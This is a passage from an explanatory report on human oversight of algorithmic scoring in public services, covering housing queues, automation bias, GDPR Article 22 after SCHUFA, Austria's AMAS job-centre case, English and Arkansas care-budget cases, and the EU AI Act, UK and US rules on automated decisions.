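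Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show that the tool improves staff decisions and that staff can oversee it effectively. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the tool only after approval. A tool that violates rights or can't be trusted would fail even if a person checked its results.

The second step of Green's argument is more convincing than the first, because it holds even if some staff oversee tools well. If an agency answers complaints about a biased score by saying that workers can override it, the agency should know how often they do so and for whom. The first step is too sweeping as a prediction about every workplace. Green mentions the Allegheny hotline as an exception, and the Colorado trial is another.

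The trial also shows that an agency can gather much of the evidence Green wants, though the Colorado county did so by using the tool on real families. Under a strict reading of his rule, the county would have had to prove the benefit before it could run the trial that measured it. A limited pilot with public approval would avoid this problem. His standard also needs to apply to whatever the agency uses now. If it applied only to new tools, a region could keep the VI-SPDAT indefinitely because nobody had yet proved that its replacement was better.

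### Which arrangements have evidence behind them

Green's question is about particular arrangements. Of those that housing agencies might use, only the case conference resembles something that researchers have tested in a randomised trial. Like the Colorado teams, a housing conference brings several people together to discuss cases with the score in front of them. Its members could also compare the candidates for one vacancy, which a caseworker who knows only her own client can't do. But there appears to be no similar trial in housing, and the members may each be arguing for a client, which the Colorado staff were not.

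Conferences take a lot of staff time. Five people who spend ten minutes on each of 2,000 households a year use about 1,670 hours, slightly more than the county workers would spend on 2,000 of the longest VI-SPDAT interviews. An agency could save most of that time by discussing only the households with a realistic chance of a place. Larger teams in Colorado produced fairer results on some measures, but the county didn't assign team sizes at random, so that isn't yet a reason to invite more people.

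Score bands would let staff choose among people with similar scores instead of following an exact order, which makes sense when a one-point difference means little. Moon and Guha have modelled how grouping people affects their chances, but a model can't show whether staff would choose well within a band. Bands also wouldn't help the man with schizophrenia, because his score of 3 would put him in the wrong band.

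Agencies often ask staff for written reasons when they depart from the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which people who had to answer for their decisions were less prone to automation bias. But requiring reasons only when staff disagree with the score mostly encourages them to agree. It would be fairer to also ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where staff followed the score.

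Supervisors at the Allegheny hotline had to approve any decision not to investigate a flagged report, so they acted as a kind of second reviewer. Workers still left 43% of the wrongly flagged reports uninvestigated, so the rule didn't prevent departures from the score. Nobody compared the hotline with one that had no such rule. The rule applied only when workers disagreed with the tool, while a blind review of a random sample would also cover cases where they agreed.

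The evidence for reserving staff time for reviews is only indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues named time as one of the conditions that probably helped the hotline workers, but they didn't vary it. The reviews need not take much staff time. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the 100 people nearest the cut-off would take about 33 hours, and reviewing another 50 chosen at random from further down the list would take about 17. The random sample matters because a badly wrong score can put someone far from the cut-off.

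Applicants have to start an appeal themselves, and Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. Green adds that a correction may come only after the harm. In a housing queue, the flat may have gone to someone else by then. An appeal, like Australia's planned review route, is also of limited use if the reviewer can't change the result.

But applicants sometimes have the missing fact. One woman told Kuo and colleagues that she had tried to phone the county to update her information and couldn't reach anyone. She had previously needed help as a foster child with no family or support, but now she was an adult with health problems and couldn't work. After the researchers explained how the score worked, she decided to send in new medical documents. Telling applicants what the score uses and answering their calls might correct some scores before anyone needed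 to appeal.

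## How courts and statutes separate advice from decision

An applicant who can't get a wrong score corrected at the office may go to court. A judge may then have to decide whether the agency's staff made the decision or only passed on an automated one, because several laws protect people more strongly against automated decisions than against decisions that staff make with advice from a computer.

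### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented.

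The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The ruling left agencies much less room to avoid the article by having someone sign each decision, which the word "solely" seems to allow.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the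 decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who refused to act, and then sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU answered yes, in three steps:

1. Calculating the score was a "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble includes measures that significantly affect a person, and the court thought this broad enough to cover a calculated probability.
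2. The decision was solely automated, because SCHUFA's computers evaluated OQ from her personal data. The GDPR calls this profiling.
3. The decision affected her significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

In the second step, the court looked at SCHUFA's calculation instead of the lender's refusal. The refusal would not have been solely automated if a bank employee had read OQ's application, which might have happened, but nobody at SCHUFA had assessed her individually. The lender's use of the score mattered only in the third step. Having an employee sign off on the result therefore doesn't stop the score from being a decision. The score might not be a decision if the employee often departs from it, because it would then no longer play what the court called a "determining role".

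This arguably stretches the text, since lawmakers wrote "solely" and the court applied the rule to a process in which a person may take the last step. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have had a right to an explanation, but the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know the formula, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score.

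The judgment left two questions open. The CJEU didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 297 of 300 low scorers clearly does, but one that refuses 200 of them may not. The CJEU also left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, partly because the German statute regulated how businesses used scores but not how SCHUFA produced them.

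### A housing score under the same reasoning

Suppose a European city buys scores from a company and passes them to a caseworker who has 60 places for 1,000 applicants. If people below the cut-off almost never get a place, whatever the caseworker thinks of them, calculating the score is probably an automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies.

The exception for contracts hardly fits a public waiting list. Consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who would lose her chance of a flat by refusing isn't choosing freely. The city would therefore need a law authorising the scoring. At a minimum, that law would have to let applicants ask for a person to intervene, give their view and challenge the result. If the score used health data, as many housing scores do, the law would also have to serve a substantial public interest.

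The judgment therefore allows housing scores to decide who is served, but a legislature has to approve them openly, with safeguards, and applicants can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Australia's parliament has given the country's home-care algorithm legal force in roughly this way, though the GDPR doesn't apply there.

The court's test leaves out half of the effect test for telling advice from decision, namely whether the caseworker's opinion could have changed the result. The judgment therefore leaves open how to treat a careful caseworker who studies every file and nearly always agrees with an accurate score.

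Simple questionnaires may also fall outside the rule. If an interviewer reads out questions like those of the VI-SPDAT and adds up the points by hand, no computer evaluates the applicant, even if the total determines her place in the queue. This reasoning does not apply to a model like the AHA, which calculates scores from databases.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw on the day of the ruling that it could apply beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that he said organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, just as they use credit agencies. The GDPR itself may change, since the European Commission proposed a package of amendments on 19 November 2025, according to a newsletter from Austria's data protection authority, Datenschutzbehörde (2025).

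### Austria's job-centre algorithm

The first important test of this reasoning in a public service came from Austria. The country's employment service (AMS) began work in 2016 on AMAS, a model that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work, and planned to require its advisers to use it from 1 January 2021.

AMAS calculated the probability that a person would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) lists the model's ten inputs in its judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023): age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered. The model did not account for motivation, addiction, debts or housing problems.

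The result put each jobseeker in one of three groups. People with high chances of finding work were to get help to find a job quickly, and those with medium chances were to get the most support. *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports that people with low chances could still use 90–95% of the services but not expensive specialist training. Much as in Poland, a jobseeker whose chances were underestimated could miss out on the most expensive help.

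The AMS said that its advisers would decide. An adviser had to discuss the result with the jobseeker before choosing a group, and to record any disagreement in the jobseeker's support agreement.

On 16 August 2020 the data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021 unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that no law authorised this kind of profiling specifically enough, and that the system breached Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but said the guidelines didn't bind the AMS towards jobseekers and nobody outside the AMS could enforce them. It was also concerned that some advisers might rely on the computer alone.

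The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. The authority had warned that advisers with little time for each jobseeker would routinely adopt the computer's result. The court replied that this concerned whether the AMS made its staff follow the rules, not whether the system itself was lawful. It therefore relied on the advisers' formal power and did not decide whether they would have time to use it.

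The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment and overturned this ruling two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It rejected the authority's first argument, finding that existing employment law described the service's tasks and data clearly enough. But it held that the lower court had misunderstood Article 22. If the probability that AMAS calculated was decisive in assigning a jobseeker to a group, calculating it was already an automated decision, even though an adviser had the final say, as a lender did in SCHUFA.

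The Verwaltungsgerichtshof added that guidelines and training might show that advisers didn't rely solely on AMAS, but that AMAS could still be decisive. Nobody had established which other factors advisers were supposed to consider or how much weight they carried, so the court sent the case back for the lower court to find out. The answer mattered because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw nothing in the employment service's statute authorising automated decisions.

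The ruling also extended SCHUFA. The CJEU had worried about one company calculating a score and another using it without being able to explain it. The Austrian court applied the same test to the AMS even though the AMS calculated and used the scores itself, which avoided that problem. By the same reasoning, a city couldn't avoid Article 22 by running its own housing model instead of buying scores from a company.

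### The ruling of 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided for the AMS, this time after examining how advisers were supposed to work with the model. According to PPC Land, it found that:

- Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing her chances.
- Their training told them to look for facts that the model left out.
- They could see an explanation of each result and ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible.
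- The software couldn't overwrite an adviser's correction.
- Offices monitored how often advisers changed results, so that managers could step in if someone simply accepted them all.

The court concluded that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value where their own assessment differed.

These are much better safeguards than Polish clerks had. Polish clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile, whereas Austrian advisers risked attracting attention if they never changed a result. The findings are good evidence that the AMS designed AMAS as advice.

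They are weaker evidence that AMAS would have remained advice. The court said there was no sign that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines, but the AMS had only piloted the system and never made it compulsory nationwide. It had also deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, which must have made it hard to count how often advisers in the pilot had changed a result. Poland's low override rate emerged only after hundreds of offices had used profiling in everyday work.

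Although the AMS won, its head, Johannes Kopf, said that the deletion had destroyed almost all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million and that the service would not revive it, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The court didn't allow an ordinary appeal. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one, but VOL.AT described the annulment of the ban as final.

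The same authority handled an easier case that September, in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later because of a credit score. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. It told the credit agency to stop calculating and sending out the customer's scores for automated decisions unless the customer consented. Such clear evidence is rare in housing queues, because they move over months and staff handle every step.

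A later Austrian ruling made it harder for people to use Article 22 to find out how a score works. A man wanted a credit agency to explain the logic behind his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court agreed with him because such scores could be decisive for customers. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided on 11 June, the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that ruling because the lower court had not first established that someone had made a specific decision about him, that the score had decisively guided it, and that it had significantly affected him.

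An applicant in 400th place on a housing list may struggle to identify a decision to challenge, because nobody has refused her anything. She could argue that the city made a decision when it put her in a low-priority group, since the Austrian court treated the jobseekers' groups in a similar way. A written notice telling her which group she was in would make that argument much easier.

### Points-based care budgets in England

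English courts have addressed this question in social care cases. In the two leading cases, nobody disputed that a person had set the budget, but the disabled people who sued argued that their councils had relied on a points system instead of working out what their care would cost.

In *R (Savva) v Kensington and Chelsea* (2010), a London council assessed an elderly woman's needs, converted them into points and used these to calculate a provisional budget. A panel then set the final amount. The Court of Appeal accepted the points system as a starting point, because the council still had to pay for whatever was necessary to meet her eligible needs. But it held that the council had to explain how it reached the final amount. In a case like hers, a list of the services she needed, with the assumed hours and hourly cost, would have been enough.

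In *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012), the council offered KM, a young man with severe disabilities, including blindness, about £85,000 a year for his care. An independent social worker thought it would cost about £157,000. The Supreme Court approved the use of a points system to produce a first figure, provided the council then costed the person's services in reasonable detail and judged whether that figure was too high, too low or about right. The judges criticised some of the council's explanations but found its final decision rational and dismissed KM's appeal.

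Neither court examined whether the points reflected the real cost of care. The Supreme Court also left open whether a council may consider its own lack of money when assessing a person's needs, although seven judges had sat partly because that question might arise. The Care Act 2014 has since replaced the statute behind both cases for adults in England, and it requires councils to give people a personal budget that states what meeting their needs will cost.

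The English approach gives caseworkers a clearer task than Article 22 does. A caseworker has to compare the figure with the services the person needs, so her signature isn't enough, even if she is free to disagree with the points. A judge can also inspect the council's costing. If the council can't produce one, it has probably treated the points as the decision.

The approach is harder to apply to a housing queue. KM's council owed him enough care to meet his eligible needs, so if a check had shown that the first figure was too low, the council would have had to pay more. A housing applicant whose score is too low can get a flat only in place of someone else, so the caseworker would also have to compare her with the applicants ranked above her.

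### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm in its home-care programme for disabled and older people on low incomes, which pays for help with tasks such as washing and eating. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person, went through an assessment and set the weekly hours using her professional judgement. From January 2016, the algorithm used the assessment answers to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Nurses still made the visits but could no longer choose the hours.

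Many people lost hours although their condition hadn't improved. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and several others sued the state's Department of Human Services. They argued that it had adopted the new method without giving the public the notice that state law required. The department's published notice of changes to the programme didn't make clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion.

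A state judge temporarily stopped the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win on the question of notice and that losing care could harm them irreparably. In May 2018 the trial judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm. The department tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, but the judge blocked that too. The state introduced a different assessment system in 2019.

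The courts didn't decide whether the algorithm set the right number of hours, or whether a state may take such decisions away from nurses. A department might have won if it had announced the change clearly and considered the public's comments. The Polish ruling against profiling also rested on a formal ground.

A procedural victory can still be valuable. If the department had announced its plan, people could have objected before losing care, and doctors and nurses could have pointed out conditions that the algorithm handled badly. But a procedural victory gives no lasting protection to someone whose needs the formula underrates, because the state can adopt the same formula again by following the required procedure.

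### Three newer tests

Newer rules are meant to cover tools that influence staff without replacing them. *When Is a Decision Automated?*, an article on fundamental rights, argues that legal definitions still handle these tools poorly and that lawmakers need a finer classification. The texts below each separate advice from decision at a different point.

| Text | Test | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
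|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Whether a tool materially influences the outcome of decisions | Makers and users of AI systems in the EU | In force, but duties for high-risk public-service tools start on 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether there is "meaningful human involvement" | Organisations under UK data protection law | New test in force since February 2026 |
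| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision | Federal agencies | In force |

The American text is guidance from the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, and not a statute.

Suppose a caseworker receives a list of 1,000 applicants sorted by score, with the top 60 marked for a place. She can strike out names, but she has only ten minutes, so she glances down the list and signs. Under SCHUFA, her signature would make little difference to whether the score counted as the decision if the order of the list almost always settled who got a place.

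### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act's preamble mentions housing assistance, so a tool that ranks people for subsidised flats probably counts as high-risk.

The Act exempts tools that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome. Examples include tools that carry out a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a later assessment. The makers of the caseworker's tool might claim this exemption by describing its sorted list as preparatory work, since a caseworker signs it afterwards.

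That argument should fail, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A score that uses personal records to estimate someone's health or behaviour is profiling. The list would therefore be high-risk even if the caseworker spent an hour on every file. This is the main difference from SCHUFA, where a score might fall outside Article 22 if its user often departed from it.

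The Act covers only AI, however. A program that adds up points using rules people wrote probably doesn't count as AI, while a model that learned its weights from past cases probably does. A city could avoid these duties by choosing a cruder tool, even though that tool might predict harm less well and determine the outcome of just as many cases.

The Act requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse a result. The agency must assign oversight to someone with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Our caseworker has the authority but hardly any time. The Act doesn't specify how long a review should take, so a regulator could find a breach only by treating time as part of the "necessary support".

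None of these duties would help an applicant yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for public services and similar uses. The original Act set an August 2030 compliance deadline for systems that public authorities were already using.

### The British and American wording

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions after leaving the EU, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

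The caseworker's ten-minute glance would almost certainly not count as enough involvement in the decision. If she read the files of everyone near the cut-off and could put someone else forward, she would have a good case that she was sufficiently involved in deciding those applications. Her involvement would still be doubtful for the person in 400th place, because she would have left that result entirely to the score.

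The British test concerns the person who takes the decision rather than the score, which was the issue in SCHUFA. A British company that only supplies scores therefore has a stronger argument that it decides nothing, and British courts don't have to follow the CJEU's judgment. Failing the test also has milder consequences in the UK, where an agency may generally take automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data such as health records are still subject to stricter limits, and these would cover many housing scores.

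The American memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, a person's access to housing or government services. This holds whether or not a person oversees the decision. A federal office that used the sorted list would have to test the tool, assess and monitor its effects, train its staff and give people a way to appeal.

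"Principal basis" is an easier test to meet than "solely" because a decision can have a principal basis and other reasons too. If the caseworker read every file but changed only two of the 60 names, the score would probably still be a principal basis for the list, but in Britain her reading might count as meaningful involvement.

But the memorandum binds only federal agencies. HUD would have to follow it if HUD itself scored applicants, but a county or Continuum of Care that ranks homeless people using HUD's money does not. Its wording therefore doesn't apply to the American caseworkers who work from such lists.
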